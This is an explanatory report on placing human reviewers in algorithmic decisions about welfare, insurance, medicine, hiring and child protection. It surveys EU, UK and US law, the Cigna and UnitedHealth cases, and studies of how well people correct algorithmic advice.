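Four properties of a decision help designers apply these arguments: its stakes, how reversible it is, how much cases differ, and whether anyone can see the errors. Designers should judge the stakes from the affected person's side, because a week's delay in a payment is trivial for the office but may leave the claimant without food. Reversibility also depends on time, since back pay restores the money but not a tenancy the claimant lost while waiting for it.

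A decision may need a person when facts outside the form could change the right answer. One way to check is to read fifty past appeals and count how many succeeded because of something the form didn't cover. If most did, the decision needs somebody who can ask questions and depart from the rule. If most succeeded because a number was wrong, better data and an easy way to correct it would probably help more than a reviewer.

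The visibility of errors is the easiest of the four properties to misjudge. Adding a reviewer where errors are hard to see helps little, because the reviewer can't see them either. Regular checks on a random sample work better, with enough follow-up to learn what really happened. The table applies the four properties to several decisions. Its entries are judgements, and another designer could reasonably change some of them.

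| Decision | Stakes | Reversible? | Do cases differ? | Who sees an error? | Where to put a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up income | Moderate | Yes, with back pay | Little | The claimant, if the letter shows the sum | At appeal, and checking samples |
| Refusing housing benefit | High | Not after an eviction | A lot | The claimant | Before the refusal takes effect |
| Calling a mammogram clear | High | Not if the cancer spreads | Little, for reading the scan | Perhaps nobody for years | Wherever trials show that people improve detection, and tracking later cancers |
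| Recalling a woman for tests | Moderate | Mostly, after some anxiety | Little | The doctor who does the tests | At the follow-up appointment |
| Translating a reminder | Low | Yes | Little | The patient, perhaps | On request |

High stakes alone do not determine where a person is needed. A refused rental application and a mammogram wrongly read as clear can both ruin a life. But the rental applicant benefits from someone who will listen before the decision, while the patient benefits from the most accurate reading available, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

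### Letting software approve but never refuse

A common compromise is an asymmetric rule in which software may approve a case or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. The rule assumes that a wrong refusal usually hurts the affected person more than a wrong approval hurts the institution. Most claimants get a quick answer, and staff spend their time on the people who could lose the most.

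Nowak (2026) proposes this rule for humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, and Nowak argues that nobody could set priorities by hand at the scale now required. AllotNet is a small model that ranks households on seven ethical criteria and builds a queue that fits the budget. It "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the queued cases, can veto the model's proposals, and sets the weight of each criterion.

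Nowak tested the model on an artificial population whose moral preferences he had fixed in advance, and the model passed all sixteen checks. It has not yet learned from real data. The tests are good evidence that the model can recover a pattern planted in the data, but they can't show whether reviewers would catch its mistakes or whether the right families would get help.

When money is short, a place far down the queue can amount to a refusal. If 1,000 households apply and the budget covers 300, then 700 get nothing, though nobody has refused them. Nowak's own example shows how large this problem could be. The Novissi programme in Togo used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29 percent of households, and its rural evaluation found that it missed 53 percent of those eligible. Under the asymmetric rule, the same scores would have put the same households at the back of the queue. (The alternatives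 were not good either. A well-calibrated test based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 percent, but Togo lacked the registry it needed, and none of 42 schemes in 25 countries missed fewer than 44 percent.)

Three additions would make the rule less misleading. The institution can treat any case that nobody has reached by a set date as a refusal, and give the household reasons and a right to contest it. Reviewers can check random households from the bottom of the queue to see who was ranked too low. Whoever sets the ranking weights should have to justify them, because that choice affects far more households than any single veto.

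Another weakness of the rule is that approvals can also do harm. A benefits office that pays too much may demand the money back a year later from someone who has already spent it. A platform that approves a post containing someone's home address puts that person in danger. In cancer screening, patients hope for a "clear" result, but a mistaken one can kill them. A better rule would let software act alone only when its mistakes would do little harm and be easy to undo, whether or not the decision is an approval.

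If the rule sends reviewers only files the software declined to approve, they may come to expect a refusal. Mixing in some files the software would have approved makes that expectation less reliable. In 2026, Washington State passed a law that will require physicians to review algorithmic decisions, according to the Social Science Research Council.

### Withdrawing the person in stages

An institution can also withdraw its reviewers gradually, as evidence about the software builds up. Suppose a health service lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and physician review has three stages:

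1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewals can involve more dangerous drugs, but unlike with a new prescription, a clinician has already chosen the medicine, so the main question is whether anything has changed. Acne is a sensible place to start with new prescriptions, because a patient who gets a rash will usually notice and can stop using the cream. But a patient who actually has a different skin condition may take much longer to find out.

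A physician who sees no serious AI errors in 100 patients can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 3 percent. If the AI makes serious errors at rate *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives an approximate upper limit for *p* of 3/*n*, so even 500 cases without an error leave room for a rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Such rates may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug whose errors kill people.

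The weekly sample has a similar limit. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the chance of finding an error in any given week is only about 18 percent. An error that affects only a small group, such as patients with a particular skin tone, could easily go unnoticed for months.

The three stages in this example depend only on the number of patients. A designer should also make each step depend on the error rate and specify in advance which events would restore full review, such as a serious injury or a new version of the model. Otherwise, the review could shrink on schedule however badly the AI performs.

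### What patients say they want

Two American surveys published in autumn 2026 seem to disagree. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of adults in Gallup's November poll are comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician can review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable, a gap of 20 points.

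*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) presents the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June. Sixty percent would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent would be comfortable (Fingerlakes1.com, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care*, 2026). Wording probably explains much of the difference from Gallup's result, because Gallup's question included a clinician who could override the AI, while "relied on" suggests a provider who simply goes along with it.

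Pew respondents' answers also varied by task. Seventy-eight percent were open to AI translating health information, 52 percent with human review and 26 percent without it. More than half accepted AI analysis of scans and lab tests under a professional's supervision, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*. For insurance decisions, 46 percent wanted no AI at all and only 5 percent would let it decide alone. Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, takes this to mean that patients reject AI for claims even with a human in the loop, but the 46 percent who do are a large minority.

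Utah's renewal programme may be ahead of public opinion. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 62.9 percent of 1,000 adults surveyed in May 2026 said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Renewing a prescription is a smaller step than adjusting one, but a patient might not see the difference.

The averages hide a difference by income. In Pew's survey, 43 percent of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with only 22 percent of lower-income adults. The people most likely to need public benefits may therefore be the least willing to have software decide about them, though none of these polls asked about welfare.

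Opinion may also be moving in both directions. Gallup found growing comfort with AI decisions, while a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found that openness to AI in one's own care had fallen from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). The polls asked different questions, so neither trend is reliable enough to base a design on.

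Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports on another study, which asked people to choose between medical visits with different features. This method comes closer to measuring how much accuracy people would give up to have a clinician involved, which a poll about comfort cannot measure. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percent more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, but the AI's accuracy mattered more than anything else. If a clinician's overrides make a screening programme less accurate, patients might well prefer that the clinician explain the result and leave the reading to the software.

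## What the law counts as human involvement

A designer who has decided where to put people in a system must also satisfy the law, and different laws use different tests. Some depend on whether software made the decision alone. Others specify which professionals may refuse someone, and the European Union's AI Act lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. In the invented housing benefit office, the caseworker has six minutes, a summary, a score and three options, and lawyers applying these tests could reasonably disagree about whether the result is a human decision.

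### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as a refusal of housing benefit. An institution may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

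If "solely" is read literally, the office could avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click once per refusal. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this quasi-automation, an otherwise fully automated process in which people serve only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism".

One of Wagner's examples is border police who search passengers that software has picked out from booking records and social media data. In theory, officers may ignore a lead. But the EU's border agency has estimated that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and the police also use the searches to calibrate the software. Wagner thinks it very unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead. The evidence for this is fairly thin, coming largely from conversations with people who know the field. The legal problem does not depend on that evidence. Once a person signs a decision, the rules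 for fully automated decisions no longer apply, and those for human decisions assume that the person actually decided.

In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities partly anticipated this problem, warning that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The caseworker in the housing benefit office has the authority but sees only a summary, so the office would struggle to show that anyone had considered all the relevant data.

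### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for someone the court called OQ, and the bank refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

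The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It checked the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. *Is there a decision?* The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating whether somebody is likely to repay.
2. *Is it solely automated?* SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
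3. *Does it significantly affect the person?* The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could say that it had merely prepared it. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the applicant would have a right to an explanation but nobody able to give one.

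After this judgment, a human signature on the final decision is no longer enough to establish human involvement. The test is how much the earlier score determines the outcome, which makes quasi-automation much harder to defend. But the court did not say how much a decision must depend on the score to meet the "strongly" threshold. A score that banks follow in almost every case meets it, while one they follow 70 percent of the time might not. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the score, because careful reviewers will usually agree with an accurate one.

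Amsterdam told the public that Smart Check involved "meaningful human intervention". Under the SCHUFA reasoning, whether the intervention was meaningful would depend on how often the enforcement employee cleared applications that the program had flagged. If almost every flag led to an investigation, the flag could count as a decision, provided that late payments and home visits are significant enough effects. The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear that it covers a score that one office both calculates and uses, where the affected person at least knows whom to ask.

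### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, score credit or set health insurance prices. Where Article 22 asks whether a person took part in a decision, Article 14 asks what the system allows a person to do. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
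- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely
- remain aware of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the last requirement is the first in EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias in the Act. They object that the duty falls on the wrong party. The *provider*, who develops the system, must enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs at the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, and psychological research attributes it partly to working conditions. The provider can add a warning to the caseworker's screen, but it can't give the caseworker more than six minutes. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

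Awareness is also a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still follow the score. But a stricter rule would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving a reviewer relied too much on the software generally requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would at least stop a vendor from treating one line of warning text as sufficient.

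Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A welfare office in an EU country has had to comply with Article 22 since 2018 but does not yet have to comply with Article 14.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

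The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the definition in effect incorporates the objection to quasi-automation. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

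The consequences of failing the test are milder in Britain than in the EU. For most personal data, a British institution may let software make significant decisions alone if it tells those affected, lets them make their case, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A lender whose reviewers rubber-stamp scores has therefore not necessarily broken the law by automating the decision, but it does break the law if it treats their approval as a human decision and leaves out the safeguards.

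The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on what counts. The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection describes a reviewer who plays an active part, considers all the available input data and other relevant factors, weighs and interprets the recommendation, and has the authority and competence to go against it. In the housing benefit office, six minutes might be enough to review a claim with one payslip this way, but it is unlikely to be enough for a self-employed tenant with a year of irregular income. The same reviewer's involvement could therefore be meaningful for one claimant and not for another.

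An institution can also avoid the test by arguing that a step isn't a significant decision. For example, in a Department for Work and Pensions trial, a model picks Universal Credit claims for review. Staff decide the claims, but the model influences who has to prove their case again. Whether that selection is "significant" probably depends on what happens to the claimant's money during the review.

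### Who may refuse care in the United States

American health insurance rules mostly regulate refusals and leave approvals alone, much like the asymmetric rule that software may approve but never refuse. They concern medical necessity, meaning whether a patient's condition justifies the treatment. They cover both prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before the treatment, and review during or after it. The stakes are large because many insurers use AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning for some task.

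The rules differ by type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. KFF reports that, under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, these insurers can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review refusals. In an example from the guidance, software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the insurer can't stop paying based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's current condition. A reviewer who sees a predicted discharge date but no recent clinical notes can't meet this requirement.

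Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, requires managed care insurers to have "an individual" with suitable expertise make refusals, but its rules do not mention AI. Most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims. A federal law, ERISA, requires "full and fair" review of those claims. According to KFF, no guidance or updated regulation yet explains what this means for AI, and ERISA would probably override state AI laws for these plans. The Department of Labor has still used ERISA to challenge automated refusals. It accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk with no individual review, and the case ended in a settlement that compensated patients.

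### State laws and the word "sole"

State laws are more specific. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, reported that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Under the best-known, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software the insurer uses must take the patient's own clinical history into account, must not rely only on group data, and must not replace the professional's judgement.

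Four more states passed laws in 2025 against using AI to refuse care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's HB 2175 requires a health professional to review a case independently before the insurer refuses it. The medical director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

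Illinois forbids the "sole" use of an automated process for refusals and also requires a "clinical peer" to make them. Without the second requirement, an insurer could comply by having anyone sign the refusal, which is the weakness Wagner identified. Specifying a profession ensures that the reviewer is able to judge the case. Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring the reviewer to actually do so, though the regulator would still need evidence of what happened during the review.

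Other states regulate the software or the insurer that uses it. KFF reports that Alabama requires insurers using AI for prior authorisation to consider each patient's clinical circumstances, Utah requires them to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated systems at any time. Inspection could be especially useful against nominal review if the commissioner asks for review times and override rates as well as the software's accuracy.

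Nearly all these laws apply only to refusals based on medical necessity. An insurer that refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment may not need a clinician. This is sensible when the exclusion is clear. But software can sort refusals into "medical" and "administrative", and that sorting determines which patients get a clinician's judgement.

Some of the state laws may not survive. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law in this way. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported in late May that states were still passing laws on AI in healthcare and that Congress had passed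 nothing significant. A national insurer would do best to design for the strictest state, since a review that satisfies Arizona's rules on human involvement would probably satisfy the other states' rules too.

### WISeR, a government pilot

Since January 2026 the federal government has itself been testing AI for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which previously required such authorisation for very few services. The pilot, called WISeR, covers selected services in six states, and technology companies run the reviews. The agency in charge has said licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision to refuse a request.

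On paper, this resembles the rule for private insurers, but the companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care. A well-qualified clinician at such a company may still be under pressure to refuse requests that the software flags. The promise to involve a clinician does not cover caseload, pay or the consequences of approving too many requests. The agency could make this promise more convincing by publishing how often clinicians approve requests that the software marked for refusal.

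### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna, checks whether Cigna accepts the procedure on a claim as justified for the diagnosis. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 refusals at a time.

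At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours at the housing benefit office's six minutes each. The 1.2-second average could include a few careful reviews, but if doctors submitted claims in batches of 50, they cannot have read most of the files.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that PxDx speeds up payment to doctors and uses simple sorting technology rather than AI. It also said that nobody is denied care because the reviews happen after treatment, though this matters less to a patient who then receives the bill. PxDx may not use AI, but that hardly affects the legal analysis, because the GDPR covers any automated processing and SB 1120 covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI.

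If ProPublica's figures are right, PxDx is a very clear case of quasi-automation. The tests would treat it differently:

- *Article 22 and the UK standard.* A reviewer who doesn't open the file cannot weigh the data, so these refusals would almost certainly count as solely automated.
- *Article 14.* The doctors presumably could reject the output, so a similar system might pass on design. The failure lies in how the insurer uses it.
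- *California.* A licensed doctor signs, which looks like compliance. But matching two codes doesn't consider the patient's clinical history, and the doctor has not replaced the software's judgement with their own.
- *Arizona.* Nobody can independently review 50 cases in 10 seconds.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case. That is probably right, since some refusals are simple and a fixed minimum would encourage reviewers to leave files open while doing something else. But it means regulators need to see time records to enforce the rules, and ProPublica got its figures from internal documents.

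Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, says that they alleged a speed of about one refusal per second in their complaint. The case is still at an early stage. The US District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October to ask to sue as a class (on behalf of everyone in the same position) and scheduled the last brief on that question for February 2027.

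### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second case is harder because the two sides disagree about what people did. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, a former health insurance executive who now criticises the industry, the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

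The patients say that UnitedHealth used a program named nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, and knew that most refusals were overturned on appeal. The program compares each patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. Potter also cites internal documents of naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program. According to these documents, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

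For a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, reviewers could not have used much judgement. If it applied to the average across patients, they could have made exceptions, but anyone who kept one patient longer would have had to discharge another sooner.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. The company says that these doctors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care, and that coordinators use it to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient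 still qualifies.

The program may matter even on this account. A patient can lose coverage at a review, so a prediction of 17 days could lead to an earlier review for someone who needs 30. The doctor might then judge the case carefully without seeing the prediction. A map of the decision chain would have to show both steps, since the medical director can correct a wrong referral but doesn't choose when the coordinator reviews the case.

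In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and Judge John Tunheim held that the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The court also excused the patients from first exhausting Medicare's appeals, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025).

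The case may therefore never decide whether nH Predict was accurate or whether Lokken needed more care. If doctors really made each decision, UnitedHealth could win even if those decisions were bad. This matters to designers because a brochure's mention of "staff review" can become a promise that a court will enforce.

In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. The court noted a Senate investigation's finding that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests they may have contributed, but other changes at the same time could explain part of the rise. The court did not require the source code. That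 seems reasonable, because the code can't show whether staff felt free to depart from a prediction, though their bonuses and disciplinary records might. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

As of September 2026, no court had found UnitedHealth liable or certified a class. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that month, denies nearly all the allegations. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask for class certification and set December 2027 as the earliest date for trial. Those dates may slip, since the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

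The legal tests give opposite results depending on whose account is right. If staff had to match the prediction, the insurer drew strongly on it in the SCHUFA sense, and ending coverage on that basis would also breach the 2024 Medicare guidance, though most of the refusals in the lawsuit predate it. If doctors judged each patient from current records, the arrangement would probably pass every test in this section. The formal procedure is the same either way, so a regulator would have to look at targets, workloads and actual decisions to tell which account is right.

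### The rules side by side

| Rule | What satisfies it | What nominal review could still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Someone with authority, competence and the relevant data decides, without drawing strongly on a score | A reviewer who departs from the score just often enough to make reliance hard to prove |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A system that a competent person can understand, override and stop, with support for staying aware of automation bias | A reviewer with an override button and a warning on the screen, but no time to use either |
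| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the role of profiling; otherwise, safeguards for automated decisions | A reviewer who writes reasons that only restate the score |
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional reviews each refusal, based on the patient's own circumstances | A doctor who opens the file but defers to the predicted discharge date |
| Employer plans under ERISA | "Full and fair" review | A brief sign-off, until guidance or a court says what the phrase means for AI |
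| California SB 1120 | A competent licensed professional makes the refusal, and the software considers the patient's history | A doctor who accepts a detailed, personalised recommendation without checking it |
| Illinois | A clinical peer makes the refusal, and the algorithm is not the sole basis | A peer who adds a signature and one standard sentence |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent judgement | A director whose independence nobody measures |
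| WISeR | A licensed clinician makes each refusal | A clinician whose employer earns more when requests fail |

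## How well people correct algorithmic advice

Most of these laws rely on a competent person overriding a system's output when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this in hiring, lending, child protection and medicine, and the results vary. At one end, people copied biased advice almost exactly. At the other, social workers used a risk score without always following it and probably spared some children an injury.

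A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overturning a right one. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of its yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer can overturn up to about 5.6 percent of the correct decisions before adding more errors than they remove. If the software is wrong only 2 percent of the time and the reviewer still catches half of its errors, the limit is about 1 percent. A reviewer who overturns 3 percent of correct decisions would therefore reduce total errors in the first case and increase them in the second.

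### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. The researchers needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

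In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of these professionals, 474 saw advice from a fair model, 477 saw advice from a generic model, and 460 saw no advice. The researchers told the generic-model group explicitly that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

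Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair models removed the preference for women, while the generic models, which strongly favoured men, turned it into a preference for men. The generic models also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality.

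Even when a model's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender gap over some 5,700 choices. An auditor who saw only the 55 percent figure might well conclude that the professionals were exercising independent judgement.

Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when it would help. The comparison probably overstates how well the models perform, because the researchers trained them on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set.

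The study also concludes that people overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic models more when the advice matched those preferences, a pattern known as selective adherence. The figures support only the weaker claim that preferences influenced people's choices. Professionals who said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often, but by about the same amount whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model.

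In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they decide at work. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they got too little feedback to judge whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual overseers are not enough and that institutions should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions for bias.

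Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference among 528 people in the United States, recruited online without regard to hiring experience. (The match with the 528 applicants above is a coincidence.) Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Other people had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equal. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could set the direction and strength of its bias.

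The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
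| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

The study's design made it easy to defer to the AI. Because the four candidates were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and a single set of résumés couldn't show that the advice was wrong. The bias was visible only across many sets, and each participant saw four. Some participants were also paying little attention. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15 percent of trials, and the researchers excluded those trials. Strictly speaking, this isn't a test of automation bias, because participants had no evidence against the output. But many real shortlists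 contain several people who could do the job, and software that always favors the same group among them can determine who gets an interview without making an obvious mistake.

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026) compared manual search by recruiters, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and fairer results were associated with more deliberation. If recruiters chose when to search by hand, the types of job could explain part of the difference.

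### Child protection

Social workers have corrected algorithmic advice better than the people in the hiring experiments did. The earliest good evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who handle calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a score from 1 to 20. The score is based on the predicted risk that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years.

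De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a technical fault that had made the software display some wrong scores. They worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the call and the family's records, which is probably how they noticed that something was wrong.

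Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated what would have happened if Allegheny's score alone had decided whom to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percent, compared with 9 percent under the workers' actual decisions. The 20 percent figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide alone. Neither study could show whether the workers' corrections made children safer.

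In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Small teams there meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect, and send an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score like Allegheny's. They discussed the rest as usual, without a score. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

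The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which the teams did not see. Children in the control group averaged 0.166 hospital visits for injuries. Giving teams access to the score reduced these visits by 21 percent, or about 34 per 1,000 children, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets the threshold (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. This is good evidence of a benefit, but it comes from one trial with results close to the significance threshold, so the trial needs repeating elsewhere.

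With access to the score, the teams investigated no more children overall and no more of those with high scores, but they chose different children. Their results therefore did not come from following the score. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

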